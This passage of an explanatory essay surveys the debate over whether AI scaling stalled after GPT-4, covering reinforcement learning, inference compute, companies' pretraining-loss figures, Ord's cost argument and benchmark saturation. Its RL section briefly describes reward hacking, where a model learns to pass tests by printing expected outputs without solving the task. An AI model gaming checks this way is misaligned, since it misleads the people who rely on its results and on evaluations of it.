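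Chinchilla appeared the same month as this prediction and showed that developers had been using much of their compute inefficiently, so models could still improve without more of it. GPT-4 followed a year later. Scaling had seemed less effective at improving some abilities, including reasoning, but reasoning is now among the areas where models have improved most.

Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. That narrower claim has held up better. Much of the later improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each problem, not from size alone. Marcus also recommended combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of ordinary software, and an agent that writes and runs a program does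 something similar. However, reasoning models still use deep learning, which Marcus said in the title was hitting a wall.

The complaint about trustworthiness has held up best. The essay cites a Google paper that found larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. Models are far more accurate now, but the irrelevant citations in OpenAI's October manuscripts are the same kind of fault.

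### Orion

The next predictions had better evidence because it came from inside AI companies. In November 2024 The Information reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was training to succeed GPT-4. Altman had told staff in May to expect it to be significantly better. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it was better than earlier models, but that the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion might not be any better at coding. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that Orion had already matched GPT-4 when only a quarter of its training was done, so the disappointment came from how little the rest had added.

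Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects several similar reports, including one from Bloomberg that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Trouble at three companies at once suggested a common cause rather than a mistake at OpenAI.

The most striking statement came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been one of the strongest believers in scale. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had "plateaued". He said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference that December, he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but the supply of internet data does not.

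Altman answered the reports by saying "There is no wall". Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, acknowledged that there was "nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years would resemble the last ten, but said he had seen scaling continue often enough to expect more of it. Both had companies to finance, and Platformer pointed out that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time.

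Some readers concluded that AI progress as a whole was slowing. Sparks (2024) wrote on 26 November, in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a commentary published by Georgetown University's law school, that the era of explosive growth in AI "may be coming to an end". Within weeks, OpenAI demonstrated the reasoning model o3. The forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that its test results were well beyond what people had expected.

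The reports themselves gave reasons to doubt the wider conclusion. The Information wrote that GPT models were improving more slowly, but also that OpenAI was prioritizing o1 and its successors. Sutskever, too, had said that scaling "the right thing" now mattered more than ever. The claim was that one method had weakened and researchers would need others, which describes the following year well.

Sutskever was right that pretraining had "plateaued" when he spoke. If he meant permanently, the word was too strong even for pretraining, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026.

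### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors* (Kahn, 2025) reports, citing two former employees, that the company originally meant the model to be GPT-5, but it never showed the expected large improvement in all areas. Outside experts guessed that GPT-4.5 had 4 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

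GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o at general-knowledge questions and, according to OpenAI, invented facts less often. But many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than reasoning models such as o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. Altman had warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks", and Marcus called it "a nothing burger".

This result is consistent with the scaling law. Under the published formula, ten times the compute, split evenly between model size and training text, removes only about 30% of the gap between a model's prediction error and the lowest error the formula allows. Such a model should be somewhat better at nearly everything, with few dramatic improvements. The expectation that each new number in the GPT series would bring another jump like the one to GPT-4 was wrong. Sceptics who had denied that size alone would produce such a jump were right about GPT-4.5.

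GPT-5 got a similar reception in August 2025, although it was a different sort of model. It could reason, and it probably wasn't built on a substantially better pretrained model. People compared it with GPT-4, which was more than two years older, and with what they had expected from a model called GPT-5. Wildeford called it a small step for intelligence but a giant leap for normal people, many of whom had never used a reasoning model. Some commentators decided that it had disproved the idea that AGI was near. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* that the only evidence he had heard for this was "GPT-5".

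Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a more measured reaction in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He relied on METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically and every 185 days in 2024, and were doubling about every 135 days in 2025. Progress had therefore sped up, though perhaps only because of a single jump with o3.

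Greenblatt still lowered his forecasts, because he had thought much faster progress was possible. At the start of 2025, he had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by that summer if developers scaled up reinforcement learning and got very large training runs to work well. Developers did scale up reinforcement learning, but no very large jump followed. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

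He took the weak returns from pretraining seriously and thought that returns from reinforcement learning might diminish too. But he also counted 2025 as evidence against the idea that AI progress had plateaued shortly after GPT-4. The same observations made both an imminent ceiling and an imminent explosion less likely. One of his readers objected that a single release was weak evidence, since OpenAI might have wanted to build a cheap model that matched its competitors' rather than the most impressive one it could.

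Greenblatt forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. This was too cautious for 2026, when METR measured considerably faster growth. Greenblatt avoided the mistake of declaring a plateau but still gave somewhat too much weight to a quiet summer.

### What sceptics and Stanford's panel say now

After the proofs of autumn 2026, few prominent critics can argue that nothing has improved since GPT-4, and most never claimed that. Marcus's objection about the Riemann hypothesis in November concerned how much people still contribute, and it could remain true for years while models keep improving.

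The computer scientist François Chollet argued more specifically that larger pretrained models would not learn, through size alone, to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this skill. Scores on the original puzzles stayed low through several generations of larger models, then rose sharply when reasoning models arrived. His prediction about size was correct, but it would have been badly wrong as a prediction about language models in general.

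Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, goes further. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they become, because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on a different approach. Success at writing proofs and computer programs does little to test his argument, because both are made of symbols. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for expecting a ceiling in mathematics or programming.

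The AI100 report of 10 November 2026 carries more institutional weight than any single critic. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its panel of 12, including the AI researchers Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. On scaling, according to Constantin, the panel warns that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to rely on longer reasoning, better algorithms and smaller models.

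This agrees with the arguments from the scaling law and from the supply of text, and it fits the events of 2024 and 2025 well. It fits 2026 less well because pretraining has begun to deliver faster gains again, although the panel may still be right about the constraints. The panel itself expected its report to "be out of date by the time you read it".

### Forecasts of very fast progress

People who expected AI to advance very quickly also have a poor record. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", saying it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Six years later, as Nautilus pointed out, no radiologist had lost a job to it. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that Elon Musk said in nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving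 cars were about a year away.

The same commenter accuses Amodei of moving a deadline. In 2023 he said on a podcast that something much like AGI might be two or three years off, and 20 months later he gave the same estimate. The models of 2026 meet some definitions of AGI and not others, so whether the first forecast failed depends on the definition. Forecasts of a plateau are also hard to test. "We may already be running into scaling limits" is almost impossible to refute because it specifies no ability or date.

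Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more specific prediction at the end of August 2025, when GPT-5 was still disappointing people. He said that "powerful AI" was on track to be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. The term comes from an essay by Amodei, who uses it for a system that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Mowshowitz quoted Clark's statement while arguing that progress had not stalled, but wrote that he would be very surprised if it happened that fast. As of December 2026, models have met Amodei's description in parts of mathematics, but it is much harder to say that they have met it in most other fields.

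## What has driven progress since 2024?

Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved, but its models improved faster than before. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Pretraining has since recovered, so progress up to late 2026 has more than one source.

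### Training on answers that a computer can check

OpenAI's chief scientist traces reasoning models to a project called RLSlow. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that its results in mid-2023 first gave the team confidence that it could scale up this kind of training. The method starts with a pretrained model and a large stock of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as sums with a known answer, programs with tests, or theorems for Lean. Training then repeats these steps:

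1. The model makes several attempts at one task, writing out its reasoning each time. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly by chance.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure subtracts the average score for that task from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

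If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. DeepSeek trained R1 in essentially this way, though its formula also divides by the spread of the scores. Nobody shows the model how to solve the task. If the right attempts tended to include checks of the working, the model will check its working more often in future.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. If it solves a task only once in 1,000 attempts, this would happen to more than 99% of groups of eight. RL therefore depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, and a better pretrained model can learn from harder tasks. Developers can also start with easier tasks or give partial credit.

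The model learns whatever earns points, which may not be what the developer wanted. A program that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs would score 1 without solving anything. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic published in December, the company runs thousands of RL environments (tasks packaged with the software to attempt and score them), and a scoring mistake in even one can encourage a model to pursue points instead of solving the task. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, writes that many of the environments laboratories buy are remarkably poor. But the laboratories still get a return on them, and Lambert considers the faults fixable, so fixing them would probably bring further gains without any new idea.

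Tasks that can't be scored automatically are a bigger problem. Pachocki acknowledges that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. In an interview The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he also discusses extending RL to longer tasks and to fields where answers are harder to verify.

### Buying accuracy with inference compute

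A trained model can do better if it uses more computation to answer. It can reason for longer, which lets it find a mistake and try another approach. It can also make many separate attempts, and some procedure then selects one.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
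|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A model that is right only one time in 100 will therefore probably produce at least one right answer in 100 attempts. But someone still has to identify it, because choosing an attempt at random gives a 1% chance of success, however many attempts there are.

A checker helps only if it rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those plus 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 495 wrong answers, so an accepted answer has only a 17% chance of being right. More attempts would not change that percentage. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the chance would be 91%. This is why inference compute is more valuable in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a good set of tests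 makes few such mistakes, than it is for a business plan.

Without a checker, a system can take the most common answer from many attempts, which works when wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer turns up 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 5% of the time, a vote among enough attempts will almost certainly pick the right one. But if one wrong answer turns up 45% of the time, voting makes the result worse, because more attempts make that answer more likely to win.

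Real attempts at a problem aren't independent, either. A model that solves 10% of problems might solve the same tenth every time and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help.

OpenAI's o3 shows both what this method can achieve and how much compute it can require. OpenAI reported that o3, using tools, scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, and 100% with a vote among eight attempts. Mowshowitz recorded in December 2024 that an early version scored 75.7% on the ARC puzzles, and 87.5% in a high-compute configuration. The high-compute configuration failed roughly half as many puzzles but used 172 times as much compute, by ARC Prize's count.

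Developers have since lowered the cost of each answer. Lambert points out that companies have often cut the cost of running a model by 10% to 30% after announcing its price. Lambert also expects much of the near-term progress to come from using more inference compute with existing tools, rather than from dramatic jumps in the models themselves.

### What the companies' loss figures show

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not pass each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. To support the idea, OpenAI published its own losses. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 research on scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December. These data help show what has been speeding up AI development, although the two disagree about how to slow it.

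Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, which comes afterwards. Comparing a model's loss with its performance after all its training therefore gives a rough idea of how much the later stages added. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
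|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Almost all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 must have come from RL, other post-training and the longer reasoning they made possible. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that disappointed many people, gained 10 points over GPT-4o with a lower loss and without that kind of reasoning. Kaplan uses the comparison to argue against relying on loss alone, since a loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

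Anthropic's history is similar. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model with an extended reasoning mode.

OpenAI's pretraining later improved again. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with little change by GPT-5.2. The loss then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November. GPT-4 therefore gave the correct next token a probability of 40% on average (geometric mean), and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

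That forecast deserves some scepticism, because loss is a poor guide to which abilities will appear. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Yudkowsky says that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The blog also warns that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its chart may not correct for this.

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 in early 2025. By April 2026 it was 0.250, and by November it was 0.237 for the best released model, Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for the strongest internal model. These levels can't be compared with OpenAI's, which are measured on its own private code, but the changes in pace can. Anthropic's loss fell roughly two and a half times as fast between April and November 2026 as it had in the two years to February 2025, whereas the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up about sevenfold.

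Part of the sevenfold acceleration may come from OpenAI catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in much the same terms. If this is right, we shouldn't expect the loss to keep falling so quickly. Anthropic's gentler curve fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

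The capability index also did not speed up along with the loss. In a research note summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a model with a weaker base that makes good use of long reasoning can match one with a stronger base that doesn't. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

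Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much of the recent progress in open-weight models came from pretraining. The study took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured their base models' losses on text written after their training. It then fitted a formula that predicts each model's Epoch index score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal losses, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores overall rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the improvement came from something other than a lower loss (the 95% range is 35% to 75%).

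Ivanov got about the same result when measuring the loss on web pages, on code or on a mixture of other text. This partly answers one of Ord's criticisms of OpenAI's chart, that recent models look better because developers now train them on more code. However, Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. Some developers of open-weight models also train them on answers from stronger models, which raises their scores in a way that frontier companies can't copy.

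Pretraining has therefore contributed a good deal to recent progress. Raschka aptly calls it "boring" but not plateauing, and Pachocki reports that models with better pretraining have become much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Better pretraining also makes the other methods more valuable, because a stronger base model solves more tasks at least occasionally, which gives RL more to reinforce.

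### Does RL create abilities or only bring them out?

RL reinforces attempts the model produced, so it might only make existing abilities more reliable. This would partly revive the claim that models recombine what they learned from text, with RL merely making the better recombinations more likely.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They sampled up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, or 1,024 in some tests, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

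The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23.8% of problems on the first attempt before RL and 28.1% after it. With 128 attempts, the base model solved about 50% and the RL-trained one 42.8%. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers found no problem among the 30 on the 2024 AIME that an RL-trained model solved and its base model never did.

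RL can narrow a model in this way while improving it. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. RL finds many successes on A and hardly any on B, so the trained model might solve A 90% of the time and never solve B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5.5% to 45%. But given 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

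However, pass@1,024 counts a problem as solved if any of 1,024 attempts matches the known answer, and a user with a new problem usually has no such answer to identify the right attempt. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k scores. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes tests.

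Xumeng Wen and colleagues still found that the objection mattered. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), they counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even when both had many attempts.

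In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained for longer, giving a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over 2,000 steps of RL on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of task that the base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues had found.

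*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) went further and used families of programming problems that the starting model never solved despite many attempts. The model would have learned nothing from ordinary pass-or-fail scoring, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After a long stretch with almost no complete solutions, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This is hard to describe as making an existing ability more reliable, at least at the level of whole solutions.

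The elicitation view may still be correct for single steps, but on long tasks, making a model's existing abilities reliable enough amounts to giving it a new one. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in five billion attempts. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model succeeds 37% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now write a proof that the base model would in practice never have written.

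Yue and colleagues were right that the modest RL runs they studied mostly strengthened abilities the base models already had, and their result is a good reason to distrust single-attempt scores as a measure of what RL has added. But it doesn't set a limit on RL in general, because the models were small, the training was short by commercial standards, and the base models could still improve.

### Toby Ord's argument about cost

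Even if RL does create abilities, it may require more compute than anyone can keep supplying. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), starting from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show accuracy on AIME problems rising with compute. On the inference chart, raising accuracy from about 20% to about 80% took roughly 100 times as much compute. The line for RL training rose only about half as steeply, so Ord estimates that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

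Ord then compares both with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that using 1,000 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 100 times as much training compute, roughly the increase from one numbered GPT model to the next. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching that improvement with RL alone would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

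RL looked cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and RL $100,000 (invented figures). Three tenfold increases in RL spending bring it to $100 million and only double the total. A fourth brings the total to $1.1 billion. Ord argued that developers had reached roughly equal spending in 2025, since xAI's chart showed Grok 4 using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Further gains would then have to come largely from inference compute, which a company pays for every time somebody uses the model.

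Ord's reasoning is sound, but his numbers rely on little data. They come from OpenAI charts that had no figures on their compute axes, covered one competition and used a score that can't exceed 100%. OpenAI drew a more hopeful conclusion when it released o3 in April 2025. It had increased both RL compute and inference reasoning by another factor of ten, and it said that performance improved with more RL compute in the same way it had with pretraining. That is compatible with Ord's estimate of how much performance improves as compute increases.

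A larger study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) by Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time on RL runs. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off, which supports Ord's argument to the extent that more RL on a fixed model with a fixed method does reach a ceiling. But the ceiling was higher for some methods and for larger models, which weakens the argument. Ord's factor of a million applies to a developer who uses more chips without changing approach, and developers keep changing their approach.

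The best evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. He said in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer, 机器之心 reports. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are about 2 × 10²⁵. By those estimates, models far more capable than GPT-4 took less than five times as much training compute. Kaplan attributes most of the gains to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any one training run.

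This counts against the idea that gains since 2024 required enormous increases in training compute. It doesn't refute Ord outright, because the figure covers single training runs, and Kaplan adds that companies still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. The figure also excludes inference, where Ord's concern about cost has more support. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations cost millions of dollars, although the ten problems OpenAI solved in August were cheap to solve.

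If Ord were right about the practical consequences, progress should have slowed once RL became expensive. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company's scores on the Epoch index separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then held fairly steady. The blogger suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both jumps. If so, RL sped up each company's progress once, and anyone who combines the two jumps will expect too much acceleration. But OpenAI's faster pace has lasted about two years without the slowdown that Ord's figures suggest. Pretraining improved in the second of those years, so it may have made up for weakening returns from RL.

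## What do tests of capability show at the end of 2026?

Weakening returns to training, which Ord expected, should show up in benchmark scores. But scores can level off while models keep improving, or jump when models have improved only steadily. We therefore need to know how a test's scores relate to ability before concluding from a chart that progress has reached a ceiling.

### How a fixed test creates a ceiling

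No model can score more than 100%. On a typical benchmark, scores stay near zero while almost every task is too hard, climb quickly once models can do the easier ones, and flatten when only the hardest are left. Over time they trace an S-curve. The simplest formula for one is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The table applies it to two invented tests as ability rises at a constant rate, in arbitrary units.

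| Ability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of difficulty 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Test of difficulty 8 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

When ability rises from 8 to 10, scores rise by less than 2 points on the easier test and by 38 on the harder one. Someone who followed only the easier test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

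Researchers call a test saturated when scores are so near the maximum that the test can no longer be used to distinguish between models. ARC-AGI-1, the original version of François Chollet's ARC puzzles, is a clear case. On the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, ten entries from June to November 2026 score exactly 98.5%, and none scores higher. The last few puzzles may be ambiguous or faulty, in which case the real maximum is below 100%. On the newest version of the test, the best score rose from under 8% to 100% between July and November.

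Scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden. In 2022 researchers reported "emergent" abilities, such as arithmetic, that seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing marking. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score about 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores about 11%, at 95% about 60%, and at 99% about 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, its scores rose smoothly with model size.

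The jump in scores makes a real difference to somebody who needs the right total, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. But a model can improve while its scores stay near zero for a long time, so a sudden jump may not reflect an abrupt change inside the model.

### Puzzles and games without instructions

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is supposed to need a different rule, so that memorised knowledge helps little. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The human score of 100% is therefore a group result, and one person working alone could well score less.

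OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 test in May 2025 (Chollet et al., *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, and by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. The best score rose only another 3.3 points by November, but gains usually shrink as scores approach 100%, so we can infer very little from this about whether the models slowed down in the second half of the year.

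A rapid rise in scores may be due to contamination, meaning that the test questions or their answers got into the training data. ARC Prize guards against this by reporting leading scores only on puzzles it has not published, but developers can still train on thousands of similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours in its reasoning, even though the puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers and the prompt does not specify which colour each number stands for. The model had evidently learned from a good deal of ARC material. It had not necessarily seen the answers, but it may do worse on kinds of puzzle that were not in its training data.

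ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model receives a 64×64 grid of coloured squares and a set of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it what the squares represent or what counts as winning, so it has to experiment. The score depends on how many actions it uses compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

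| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | | |
| March 2026 | Best at ARC-AGI-3's launch | | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

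The November scores for the standard setup come from Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the setup, which was presumably the adapted one because the score is so far above 79%.

The two setups differ in what a model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup uses software from the model's developer to preserve the rest of its reasoning, and condenses that reasoning when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort.

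OpenAI had raised this problem in the summer. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and that OpenAI responded with a much better result from its own software. Zeng and colleagues went further with software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing its weights. The team could have tuned its software to those games because they were public, and it also reran the games that went badly and kept the better score. Even so, the official score of 7.8% was clearly far below what July's models could do.

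Part of the leap from 8% in July to 99.9% in September came from removing a handicap. The rest was real improvement, since scores in the unchanged standard setup rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. ARC Prize now reports both results. It keeps the standard setup because that setup treats every company's model alike, which makes it better for comparing models. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players didn't lose their train of thought after every move.

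In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people, needing far more trial and error even in games they could finish. The whole test cost about $19,000 in that setup and $26,000 in the standard one, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game. ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are small, their rules never vary and each has a fixed goal.

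### Research mathematics

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, followed the same curve in 14 months. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is a few dozen research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. Each has a definite answer, often a large number, so a program can mark it and a guess will almost never be right. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved. On a set this small, that score means it missed about one problem. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

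The two scores don't cover exactly the same problems because of the revision, but that could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points. Contamination is a more serious worry. In early 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the original benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but outsiders can't check that. The open problems that models solved in the same autumn are more reassuring, because they had no solutions to leak.

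FrontierMath can no longer measure progress among the best models. They are at least good enough to solve its Tier 4 problems, but a model that could barely solve them would get nearly the same score as one that solved them easily.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon avoids a built-in maximum by measuring the tasks instead of the percentage a model gets right. The procedure has four steps:

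1. People with the relevant skills attempt each task. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task several times, about eight in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which summarises the method.
3. A fitting program finds the S-curve that best relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

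The curve can be written as

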